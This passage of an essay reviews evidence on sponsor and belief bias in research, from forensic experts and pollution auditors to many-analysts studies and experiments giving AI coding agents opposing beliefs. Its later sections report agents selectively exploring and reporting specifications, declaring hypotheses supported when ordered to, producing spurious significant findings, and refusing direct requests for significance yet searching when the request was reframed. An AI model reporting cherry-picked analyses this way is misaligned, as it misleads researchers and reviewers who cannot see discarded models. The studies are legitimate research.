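Of the participants who answered without first seeing an expert panel's solution, 88% were wrong. Wong and colleagues measured each person's error as the distance between their answer and 50%. Across the whole experiment, the average error was 3.7 points larger for the prosecution's experts than for the defence's, with the blinded group in between. The overall effect of the assigned side was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.09), and it weakened when they excluded people who seemed to have misread the question. They found no clear advantage from blinding and called the evidence of allegiance modest.

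Even "modest" overstates the result, because the measure ignores the direction of errors. A prosecution expert who gives the most common answer, 10%, badly understates the client's case, but the measure treats that answer the same as 90%, which overstates the case by the same amount. Allegiance means that errors favour the client, and larger errors are not evidence of that. The test could also have understated allegiance, because nobody met a lawyer or expected more work from one. The small result is therefore weak evidence of what blinding would do for experts with real clients.

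### Mixed results since 2013

Other laboratory experiments have not always produced the effect. Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues found it in three experiments on the reliability of witness statements, reported in *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions* (2020). Arbiyah and colleagues then used the same materials and hiring letters but, according to Otzipka and Volbert, failed to induce it.

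Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment included a neutral group, which Murrie's lacked. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse, along with a letter from either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Among those who used the standard German method, the average credibility rating was 28 out of 100 when the letter came from the alleged victim's lawyer, 24 when it came from the court and 22 when it came from the defence. The ratings followed the expected order, but across the whole sample the effect of the hiring party fell just short of significance (p = 0.060).

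The choice of evidence did differ significantly (p = 0.047). Participants hired by the defence put more weight on facts that undermined the allegation than those hired by the victim's lawyer. The p-values of 0.060 and 0.047 are too close to treat one outcome as a failure and the other as a success. Both fit a small effect that the sample was barely large enough to detect. Ratings were low in every group, perhaps because German experts must rule out alternative explanations before they call a statement credible, so allegiance had less room to lower them.

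Instructions meant to remove the bias have mostly not helped. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants compare hypotheses in a structured table, which made no significant difference. Short found that participants who read one side's correspondence and expert report tended to agree with that side, and that explaining an expert witness's duties did not help. That second experiment had only 38 participants, and in both experiments the correspondence and report gave participants arguments as well as an employer.

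The 2013 experiment is still the best evidence because its participants were practising experts who believed the job was real. But it is only one experiment, and it would be hard to repeat now that its deception is well known in the profession.

### Auditors who report on the plants that pay them

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the combined effect of changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant normally chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to place a random half of 473 plants under a new system. The researchers assigned these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency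 repeated a sample of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

In 29% of audits under the old system, auditors reported a reading below the legal limit when the repeat measurement was above it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

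The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant and how much from the fee or the checks. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy added to the effect. The experiment also can't separate selection from influence, because a plant that can't choose its auditor can neither pick a lenient one nor threaten to replace a strict one.

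Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems, the improvement remained, so a different set of auditors is unlikely to explain it. The same people reported differently when their incentives changed, which is influence, even if the old incentive was partly the fear that a plant would select another auditor the next year.

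### From experts and auditors to researchers

The Gujarat result is large, but much of it concerns outright falsification. Some audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, so the auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Choosing a convenient statistical test is much less blatant, and few research findings can be checked by sending a second team with the same instrument two weeks later. The experiment is better evidence for random checks and independent payment than for how much sponsors influence research.

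Murrie's experts are more comparable to researchers, since they seem to have been sincere. They had a few files and a short briefing, and nobody was going to publish or replicate their scores. Researchers usually have more data and expect referees to read their work, which should discourage claims that the data plainly contradict. But referees mostly see the finished paper and not the analyses that its authors tried and dropped. More data also let researchers try more specifications, and a researcher may spend years with a sponsor, whereas these experts spent 15 minutes with a lawyer. Murrie and colleagues argue that longer contact strengthens allegiance in real cases, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

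We therefore can't use the three-point gap to work out how much to discount sponsored research. But the bias should again be larger where the work requires more judgement. Counting deaths in a randomised trial leaves an investigator little room to help a sponsor, just as scoring an offender's age on the Static-99R leaves an expert little room to help the paying side. There is more room in deciding whether a drug caused a patient's arrhythmia, or how warmly to recommend the drug in a paper's last paragraph, because these decisions require more judgement, as does deciding whether a man is charming.

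## Many teams, one dataset: do researchers' beliefs predict their results?

Statistical analysis also leaves much to judgement. Two competent researchers with the same survey can disagree about which countries to include, how to measure the main variable and which regression to run. In a many-analysts study, the organisers give independent teams the same data and question, then collect their results.

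Because the teams all use the same data and the organisers include every submitted result, whichever way it points, neither the data nor selection by journals can explain why teams disagree. The disagreement comes mostly from how they specify their models. Teams can still select which results to report, since analysts can try ten models and submit three.

The teams' beliefs are also not randomly assigned. Teams with different beliefs may have had different training, and that alone could explain a link between their beliefs and their results.

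### Red cards in football

In an early example, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, of 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Each team reported an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players divided by the odds for light-skinned players, so 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found that dark-skinned players were significantly more likely to get red cards, and nine found no significant relationship. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables.

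Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the spread in results. But 29 teams are too few to rule out a link. With that many, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so a moderate one could easily have been missed.

### The immigration study

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, recruited many more teams to test a more political hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social programmes. In all, 158 researchers in 71 teams submitted usable results, although some accounts count 73 teams.

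Each team of one to three people first reproduced a 2014 paper by Brady and Finnigan, which had found no effect in 17 European countries, and then extended the analysis as it saw fit. The data came from five waves of an international survey, from 1985 to 2016, that asked whether the government should be responsible for things like jobs, health care and housing. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, so nobody needed a striking result to get published. Starting from a null result may also have pulled the later estimates towards zero.

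The teams submitted 1,253 models, a median of 12 each. To make the results comparable, the organisers converted each one into an average marginal effect, the change in the probability that someone supports government provision when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The 10th percentile of these estimates was −0.071 and the 90th was 0.052. The lower figure implies that a five-point rise in the immigrant share would cut support by about 35 percentage points, which is hard to believe from any team. Differences between teams in these extreme estimates became important later.

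In *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out that most of the teams' standardised estimates were very close to zero, with 90% between −0.037 and 0.037. The apparent conflict came largely from significance tests, in which 25% of estimates were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive and 58% neither. In their *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke agreed that a focus on significance can mislead, and noted that 28.5% of the teams' written conclusions supported the hypothesis even though the effects were small.

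The teams also had some freedom over the question itself. Engzell (2023) observed in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that they could choose between two main measures of immigration and six measures of policy support. A team that relates arrivals to support for pensions and a team that relates the foreign-born share to support for job guarantees might disagree and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023) replied in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence of the design, but some of the apparent disagreement about method is still a difference in what the teams studied.

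Before the analysis began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6. Nobody chose 0, and only 7.7% (about 12 people) chose 1 or 2. The 2022 paper tested whether these attitudes and many features of the models explained the differences between estimates. It found no significant role for attitudes and concluded that "researcher characteristics do not explain outcome variance".

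### Controlling for the choice that carries the effect

George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, doubted that conclusion and reanalysed the public data. Nate Breznau, who had led the original project, joined him, and they published *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026). Their main objection is that the 2022 regression held the teams' methods fixed. If attitudes affect results by changing which methods a team chooses, a comparison between teams with the same methods will miss the effect.

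A little algebra shows why. Let I be a team's attitude to immigration, S a number that describes its specification and Y its estimate. Suppose that

$$S=\lambda I+u,\qquad Y=\beta S+\gamma I+v$$

where u and v stand for everything else. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$Y=(\gamma+\beta\lambda)I+\beta u+v$$

The total effect of attitude is γ + βλ. A regression that includes both I and S estimates only γ, the part that does not pass through the specification. Statisticians call S a mediator because part of attitude's effect on the outcome passes through it.

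In a many-analysts study, γ should be close to zero, because two teams that run the same model on the same data will get the same number, whatever they think about immigration. The better the 2022 regression described each team's methods, the less variation was left for attitudes to explain. Similarly, comparing Morganroth and Lown on the same measure of success would have removed most of their disagreement about the heart drugs.

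This argument is correct, and it applies to any study that tests whether funding or belief changes results while controlling for design. But it shows only that the 2022 test could not rule out an effect of attitudes. We need to look at the data without those controls to see whether there was one.

### A small gap that grew

Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams into three groups. A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member had answered 1 or 2. According to their *Supplementary Materials* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), two teams met both conditions, and counting them as pro-immigration made almost no difference to the results.

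| | Pro-immigration | Moderate | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 31 | 31 | 9 |
| Average estimate, unadjusted | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Adjusted difference from moderate teams | +0.027 | – | −0.057 |
| Average score from other participants (standardised) | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The unadjusted averages fall in the expected order, but the gap between the anti-immigration and pro-immigration teams is only 0.033. The groups differ more in their extreme results. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

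After adjustment for team size, statistical skill, experience of the topic and academic discipline, the gap between the outer groups grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031, 95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). Nearly all of the growth came from controlling for discipline. Borjas and Breznau did this because training in a discipline could shape both a researcher's politics and their methods, which would confound the comparison.

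Controls more often shrink a gap than enlarge it, but an invented case with two disciplines shows how this one could grow. In each discipline, pro-immigration teams report estimates 0.08 higher than anti-immigration teams, but sociologists' methods give estimates 0.08 lower than political scientists' methods. If 80% of the pro-immigration teams are sociologists and 80% of the anti-immigration teams are political scientists, the difference in methods offsets 0.048 of the gap, leaving a raw gap of 0.032. Controlling for discipline then gives the full gap of 0.08.

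For the real result to be sound, pro-immigration researchers on the real teams must similarly have clustered in disciplines, or mixtures of disciplines, whose methods tend to give lower estimates. Borjas and Breznau explain why discipline might matter, but not why it should matter in this direction.

They also tried to identify the choices that carried the effect. The original project had recorded 103 decisions, and they concentrated on five:

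- whether to combine the survey questions into a single index
- whether to measure immigration as a stock of residents or a flow of arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from all the models that used it and called this average the combination's expected effect. The adjusted gap in expected effects between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.058, or 68% of the 0.085 gap in actual estimates. With a different measure of a team's attitude, the share was 54%.

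That calculation is partly circular. If only one team used a combination, the combination's expected effect is that team's own average, which will match the team's results whether or not the five choices caused them. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this could easily matter. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected effects, and there were only nine anti-immigration teams. The two-thirds figure is therefore probably too high. It would have been safer to calculate each expected effect from other teams' models, or to run every combination on the data. However, a later simulation that Borjas and Breznau cite supports the general idea that combinations of choices matter more than single choices.

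Other participants had also scored the model descriptions without knowing which team wrote them or what results the models gave. Moderate teams got the highest scores, which Borjas and Breznau take as evidence that ideology lowers research quality. However, pro-immigration teams got the lowest scores, even though the anti-immigration teams' adjusted estimates were further from the moderates'. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that reviewers may simply have preferred conventional models, which are not always more accurate.

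### Four teams and a disputed coding decision

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduced the published numbers but rejected the conclusion. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), they argue that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that those estimates contradict the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include those teams, the effect was no longer significant.

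Nobody deleted these teams from the dataset. They dropped out because of how controls for discipline work. Leaving aside the other controls, and treating each team as one observation, the estimated effect of attitude is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_r (I_r-\bar I_{g(r)})(Y_r-\bar Y_{g(r)})}{\sum_r (I_r-\bar I_{g(r)})^2}$$

where g(r) is the disciplinary category of team r and the bars mark averages within that category. The formula compares each team only with others in its own category. A team that is alone in its category has no one to compare with. Its attitude equals the category's average, so it adds zero to both sums, whatever it found. Borjas and Breznau gave separate treatment to, for example, three-person teams made up mainly of sociologists but led by a political scientist, and a category that narrow can easily hold just one team.

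Auspurg and Brüderl also object that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the 2022 paper. They report that with the 2022 paper's choices, the effect is again indistinguishable from zero. Weighting is difficult here because some teams submitted three models and others more than thirty. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024), a review of many-analysts studies, left out the immigration data because it was unclear which estimate should represent each team. Borjas and Breznau gave every team equal total weight, which is reasonable but is one of several options.

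The comment also challenges the growth of the gap. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026) quotes the comment's warning that an association that appears only after adjustment often comes from a badly specified model, unless theory predicts the pattern. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models. The effect of ideology was not significant in the 81 that avoided the disputed choices. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

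Borjas and Breznau had run a similar check with 883 models, and the effect was significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. The two counts can both be accurate because each pair of researchers decided which choices to vary. Neither set is a random sample of reasonable models, and all the models use the same 71 teams, so neither percentage is the probability that the effect is real.

### The reply

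Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. They call the claim of a coding error involving the four teams "simply false". In response to the wider charge that their results are fragile, they say their paper had already acknowledged its small sample and its reliance on data collected for another purpose, and that the comment contains no new evidence that would require them to correct their conclusions.

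Their objection to the word "error" is reasonable. Their supplementary materials set out the discipline categories, and if the code followed that description, the coding was a decision, not a mistake. They also tried two other ways of coding discipline, including one that used only the lead researcher's field, and reported similar results. Using only the lead researcher's field should leave fewer teams alone in their category, which counts against the idea that narrow categories explain everything. But a finding about 71 teams is fragile if it loses significance when four omitted teams are included, whatever the reason for omitting them. Acknowledging in advance that the sample is small does not make the finding less fragile.

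In a preprint version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased, because they have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust. That record could equally come from selection, since people who check others' work tend to choose papers that already look doubtful, and a check that confirms the original may be harder to publish. In any case, the critics' record doesn't affect whether four teams dropped out of the comparison.

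In *The new rule in economics* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman mocked how both sides used significance. Borjas and Breznau starred results with p below 0.10 in their original tables and results with p below 0.20 in a table in their reply. The 0.10 threshold is common in economics, as several of Gelman's readers pointed out. The main gap of 0.085 had a p-value of 0.008, so it did not depend on a lenient cut-off. Gelman's more useful point is that a noisy estimate is still some evidence about the direction of an effect, provided nobody selected it for being large.

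### How much survives

The argument about mediators still holds because it doesn't depend on how anyone coded disciplines. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that ideology had a large effect in this experiment. The raw difference between the groups is small. The large difference depends on a control whose role nobody has explained, and on choices of outcome and weighting that are the opposite of what the earlier paper's rules would require. Breznau and Borjas themselves say in City Journal, writing for a general audience, that the average impact of the skew was small and that the extremes stood out.

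The dispute doesn't show that ideology had no effect, either. If the true gap were 0.033, equal to the raw difference, a study with a standard error of 0.031 would find a significant gap less than one time in five. Any significant estimate would have to be at least 0.061, nearly twice the true size. A sample with nine anti-immigration teams is therefore likely to miss a modest effect or exaggerate it.

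Borjas and Breznau recognised this weakness and also compared the 31 pro-immigration teams with the other 40. They again found more positive estimates in the pro-immigration group, although they used the same disputed data. Another problem is that participants knew the organisers would see their answers about their attitudes, so some who favoured tougher laws may have given a moderate answer. That would make the groups less distinct and could hide part of a real difference.

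### Wanting a result and expecting it

The immigration survey measured what researchers wanted from policy. The organisers also asked what effect they expected to find, and 55% thought that immigration somewhat reduces support for social programmes, while 37% expected no effect. These expectations barely correlated with attitudes towards immigration law (−0.08). Borjas and Breznau report in their supplementary materials that the expectations did not significantly predict the estimates.

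In both the football and immigration studies, analysts' expectations did little to explain their results. The contested evidence concerns only preferences, and it isn't obvious which result a supporter of immigration should prefer. A reader of the blog post remarked that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. If some pro-immigration researchers hoped for a negative result and others for a positive one, averaging across them would understate the effect of preferences.

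A third project asked teams whether religious people report higher well-being, and recorded their beliefs before and after the analysis. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* reports that 74% of teams thought the link likely beforehand and 95% did afterwards. Forty-five per cent of teams became more confident, 10% became less confident, and the rest did not change their minds. When most analysts expect the same result, there is little variation in prior beliefs to compare with their results. The shift also shows why organisers need to record beliefs in advance. If they had surveyed teams only after the analysis, they could easily have mistaken an effect of the results on beliefs for an effect of beliefs on the results.

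Many-analysts studies also leave out the people who decide what to publish. Better experiments have tested whether those people favour conclusions that match their politics. Borjas and Breznau describe a classic one in which Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists a manuscript about students who had occupied a university building. The versions differed only in whether the activists or the other students had higher well-being. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when it favoured the activists. Finseraas and colleagues later gave Norwegian researchers a fictitious study of majority–minority relations with a randomly chosen conclusion, and those who saw the left-liberal version rated the same research design more highly. Because chance decided which conclusion a reviewer saw, the quality of the work can't explain the difference in ratings. These experiments are stronger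 evidence that ideology affects which studies get published than the immigration data are that it affects how researchers analyse data.

### Influence of belief, or a trace of training?

Even if the gap of 0.085 were confirmed, it would not show that attitudes changed anyone's analysis. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that ideology was not randomly assigned and that this limits what they can infer about causes, although elsewhere in the paper they write that ideology "influences" estimates.

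The controls for discipline can't rule out training as the explanation, because researchers in the same discipline can be trained very differently. Suppose one sociologist learned multilevel modelling from a left-wing supervisor, and another learned simpler regressions from a conservative one. Each might share their supervisor's politics and keep using their supervisor's methods, without politics ever affecting their choice of model. Their results would differ in the way the hypothesis predicts, but because of their training, which the controls for discipline don't capture.

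Belief may also come before training. If students' views on immigration lead them to choose sociology over economics, discipline is a mediator, and controlling for it repeats the mistake that Borjas and Breznau found in the 2022 paper. The small raw gap might then be closer to the total effect of belief than the large adjusted gap. The data don't show which came first, and the order probably differs between researchers.

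Borjas and Breznau also suggest how attitudes could influence results without any intent to mislead. Analysis takes time, and a researcher may stop once a result makes an appealing story. Someone with other politics would find a different result appealing. But the teams handed in only their final models, so there is no record of what they tried and dropped. A log of every model each team ran, in order, would help distinguish this kind of influence from habit. If teams were following habit, their first model would more often be close to their last, whereas under influence they would more often keep revising until the estimate suited their views.

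No such log exists for the 71 teams, and experimenters can assign opposing beliefs to AI agents analyzing the same data, but not to sociologists. If the correlation is real, the safest reading is that teams with different politics tend to produce estimates that lean in different directions. A reader could use a team's politics to guess which way its estimate is likely to err, but couldn't conclude that those politics had changed the estimate.

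## AI agents given opposing beliefs about the same data

An AI coding agent is a language model that can open files, write and run code, read the output and decide what to try next. It can do much the same job as one of the 71 immigration teams in about 15 minutes. With an agent, unlike with a sociologist, experimenters can assign a belief by writing it into the instructions, and they can log every statistical model the agent fits, including the ones it discards.

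The human studies could not separate the effect of researchers' beliefs from the effect of their training. Copies of the same language model have had the same training, so two agents can differ only in the belief they are given. Running the same model without the belief supplies the missing Y(0), the result the agent would have reached without it. Agents' output varies randomly, so experimenters need many runs with and without each belief.

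### Ten rounds of ten models

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents four questions on which human researchers have disagreed. The questions were whether immigration affects support for social programmes, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, they described two scientists with opposing views and gave each description to 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They did not ask for a particular result in any description. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

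For immigration, the agents used the same surveys as the human teams. Agents with pro-immigration instructions reported estimates 0.020 higher on average than those with anti-immigration instructions. The gap among 42 human teams was 0.028, and Miao and colleagues conclude that the agents reproduced 72% of it.

The human benchmark is weak because it comes from the data that Borjas and Breznau, and Auspurg and Brüderl, dispute. The agents' gap is only about a quarter of the adjusted human gap of 0.085. According to their methods section, Miao and colleagues also sorted the human teams by whether they expected immigration to reduce support. That expectation had almost no correlation with what researchers wanted from immigration law. The agents' instructions combined the two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wanting a result from the effect of expecting it.

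Miao and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that needs no human benchmark. They shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with attitudes. The two groups of agents still reported estimates 0.008 apart. Because the shuffled data contained no real effect, this gap must come from how the agents analysed the data.

### Exploring analyses and choosing one to report

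The logs show where the bias entered. Let G₁ and G₁₀ be the average gaps between the opposing groups in the first and tenth rounds, and let G_R be the gap between the results they reported. Then

$$G_R-G_1=(G_{10}-G_1)+(G_R-G_{10})$$

The first bracket is the part of the gap due to exploration, meaning which analyses the agents tried. The second is the part due to which result they chose to report. On all four questions, the gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents explored, and widened again when they chose what to report, and both parts were substantial.

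In the immigration data, analyses that used the stock of foreign-born residents usually gave negative estimates, while those that used the flow of arrivals gave positive ones more often. The pro-immigration agents used flows more and stocks less than their opponents did. In one case, two opposing agents got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent pattern. The pro-immigration agent objected that the regression "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to compare each country with itself over time. The objection is reasonable, but the anti-immigration agent, whose belief the estimate supported, did not raise it.

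Human teams might start further apart than copies of one model, because their habits differ. The instructions also encouraged the agents to diverge. Every round began with the reminder "Recall your perspective on this research question", and the descriptions told the agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible.

### What the reviewers could not see

After an agent had checked the 160 reports and repaired faulty statistical inference, an AI reviewer running a different model passed 137 of them (86%) as free of major errors. The pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs, and the gaps above include only reports that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40.

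The human and AI reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had picked it for its result. The AI reviewer also predicted the human reviewers' decisions poorly. It agreed with their majority on 28 of the 40 reports, which is no better than chance if it passed those reports at its usual rate of 86%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would agree just as often.

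Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, also found that written AI reviews left the spread of estimates almost unchanged among 150 agents testing six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. The spread shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because the agents imitated those reports.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number that shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone might reasonably have run. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value. Let T(A) be the result that analysis A gives on the actual data, let t₀ be the reported result, and let Π be a distribution of acceptable analyses. Then

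$$m=2\min\{\Pr_{A\sim\Pi}[T(A)\le t_0],\ \Pr_{A\sim\Pi}[T(A)\ge t_0]\}$$

Suppose there are 200 acceptable ways to analyse a survey, all equally likely, and a team reports a fall in support of four percentage points with p = 0.001. If only three of the 200 analyses show a fall at least that large, the m-value is 2 × 3/200 = 0.03. If 80 of them do, the m-value is 0.80, but the p-value is still 0.001 because it accounts only for variation between samples under a fixed analysis. The m-value measures how extreme the team's result is among the acceptable analyses of the same sample.

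Miao and colleagues compared 897 estimates from the human teams with the distribution of 4,392 analyses by their agents, including some with no stated belief. Of the human estimates, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, which marks them as extreme relative to the agents' analyses. Random draws from those analyses would give 5%. Miao and colleagues say this excess is consistent with substantial selective reporting.

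That reading depends on the agents having covered the range of reasonable analyses, and they probably did not. About a fifth of the human estimates came from types of model that the agents never used, and Gao and Xiao's agents also explored a narrower range of methods than human analysts had. An honest human analysis can get a low m-value just because agents rarely try it, and it may even be the best analysis. If most analysts of a heart drug trial counted irregular beats and one counted deaths, the analysis of deaths could well get the lowest m-value.

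### Believers and hired advocates

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared giving AI agents a belief with ordering them to find support for it. They ran four language models 4,946 times on three datasets: the football red cards, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys that record how much television news people watch. They fixed the quantity the agents had to estimate, so agents could not disagree just by answering different questions.

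The agents received one of five instructions:

- a neutral request for a rigorous analysis
- the same request, with the statement that the analyst suspects the hypothesis is false
- the same request, with the statement that the analyst is convinced the hypothesis is true
- an order to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support
- a stronger version of that order, which made support the main goal and added "I DONT CARE HOW"

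The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the strongest order to find support than under the sceptical instruction, by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and 66 in the programming trial. Most of these gaps came from the orders to search for support, since the results under the sceptical and convinced instructions differed only modestly. That difference was modest even though the analyst had an interest in the answer under the convinced instruction, which described the analysis as the last piece of evidence for a paper headed to a top journal.

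The convinced agent resembles a believer, who expects a certain answer but still wants to know whether it is true. The agents ordered to find support are closer to hired advocates, who make the best case whatever they believe. In this experiment, advocacy moved conclusions much further than belief did. But few sponsors would put the fifth instruction in writing, and none of the five resembles the lawyer's hints in Murrie's experiment. The gaps of 34 to 66 points are therefore better evidence of how far an analyst can push a dataset on request than of the effect of an ordinary grant.

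Bertran and colleagues also used an AI auditor, which read the full transcript of each run. It rejected 21 to 23% of runs under the first three instructions and more than half under the orders to find support. Rejecting these runs reduced the gaps but didn't close them. The auditor must have succeeded partly because the ordered searches were so blatant, but it could also see the searches, unlike reviewers who read only a summary.

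### A verdict that moved more than the estimates

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the immigration question. Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three sets of instructions. When the instructions stated a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimate of both agents barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance.

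The third set of instructions told the agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%. Codex declared it supported in five runs, up from three, and its estimates also changed little. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents were biased in how they interpreted their estimates rather than in how they produced them.

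Their measure exaggerates that contrast because it averages all the models in a run. An agent can fit 50 models and base its verdict on the few most negative ones, which changes the verdict but not the average. Much of what they call interpretation could therefore be the agent's choice of which result to report.

They also suggest that Claude Code reached more favourable verdicts by leaving out of its plans any rule for what would count as support. Their counts suggest that this explains only a small part of the difference. Among runs with a rule, none of the 11 under the neutral instructions ended in a verdict of support, compared with at least six of the eight under the instructions to find support. In a few of these eight, the agent adopted a looser rule or stretched the one it had, so having a rule was not enough to restrain it.

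### Why a stated belief mattered in only one experiment

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents worked | Ten rounds, with earlier results in view | Freely, towards a fixed quantity | From a plan written before any analysis |
| Outcome compared | One estimate per agent | Share of runs declaring support | Average of all estimates, and verdicts |
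| Effect of a stated belief | Clear gap between opposing beliefs | Modest | None detected |
| Effect of an order to find support | Not tested | Large | Large for one agent's verdicts, small for the other's |

Both experiments that ordered agents to find support found that such orders can change conclusions far more than a stated belief does, although they mostly had no effect on Codex. The results differ on the effect of a stated belief alone. Fixing the quantity in advance doesn't explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues also tried this and the gap remained. They found a gap with Codex as well, though with an older model than the one Alizadeh and colleagues used.

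The number of rounds is a more likely explanation. Miao's opposing agents barely differed in their first round, when they had no results to react to. Alizadeh's agents had to write their plans before seeing any results and were told not to tune their results, so a belief had less opportunity to affect what they tried next. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared one belief with none, which should produce a smaller difference than the two opposing beliefs that Miao and colleagues compared. An experiment that varied only the number of rounds, or only the reminders, could test these explanations.

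### A prompt is neither a conviction nor a salary

Developers train language models to follow instructions, so an agent told that it favours tougher immigration laws may imitate the way human writing portrays such a researcher. The difference between opposing agents' results would then partly reflect this imitation. Agents may also already know the published results. In pilot runs, some of Bertran's agents recalled earlier findings instead of analysing the data.

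Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, measured the beliefs that models already had instead of using role-play. He then gave them identical data under different labels. In one task, he presented the same medical records as describing throat cancer after alcohol use, after COVID-19 vaccination or after an unnamed exposure. Across 1,800 runs in medicine, elections and geopolitics, agents more often accepted a claim when it fitted their existing beliefs.

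This may not be bias, since a careful analyst should demand more evidence for a less plausible claim. Yang therefore also examined how the agents worked. Some searched longer or chose different specifications when the label changed, but this pattern was clear only in the medical task. Because Yang could not control what the agents believed, only the label they saw, his experiment has less of the control that makes agents useful.

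None of these experiments tested the effect of money. Agents can distort an analysis even without a belief or a sponsor, if they are asked for a finding. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave newer agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. A test fixed in advance would find one about 5% of the time.

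*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment in which the wording of the prompt changed what two coding agents did. They refused direct requests for significant results as misconduct, but searched through specifications when the prompt presented the search as a way to report uncertainty. A salaried researcher doesn't need to be told what the sponsor hopes for. Researchers can also learn over time which findings bring more work, whereas Alizadeh's agents began every run with no memory of the last one.

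## Industry-funded and independent trials compared

No company paid for the analyses in the AI experiments. The largest body of evidence on real sponsors comes from medicine, where most trial reports declare their funding, so reviewers can sort them by funder.

The main summary of this evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. Cochrane is an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review drew on 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding. The papers together covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

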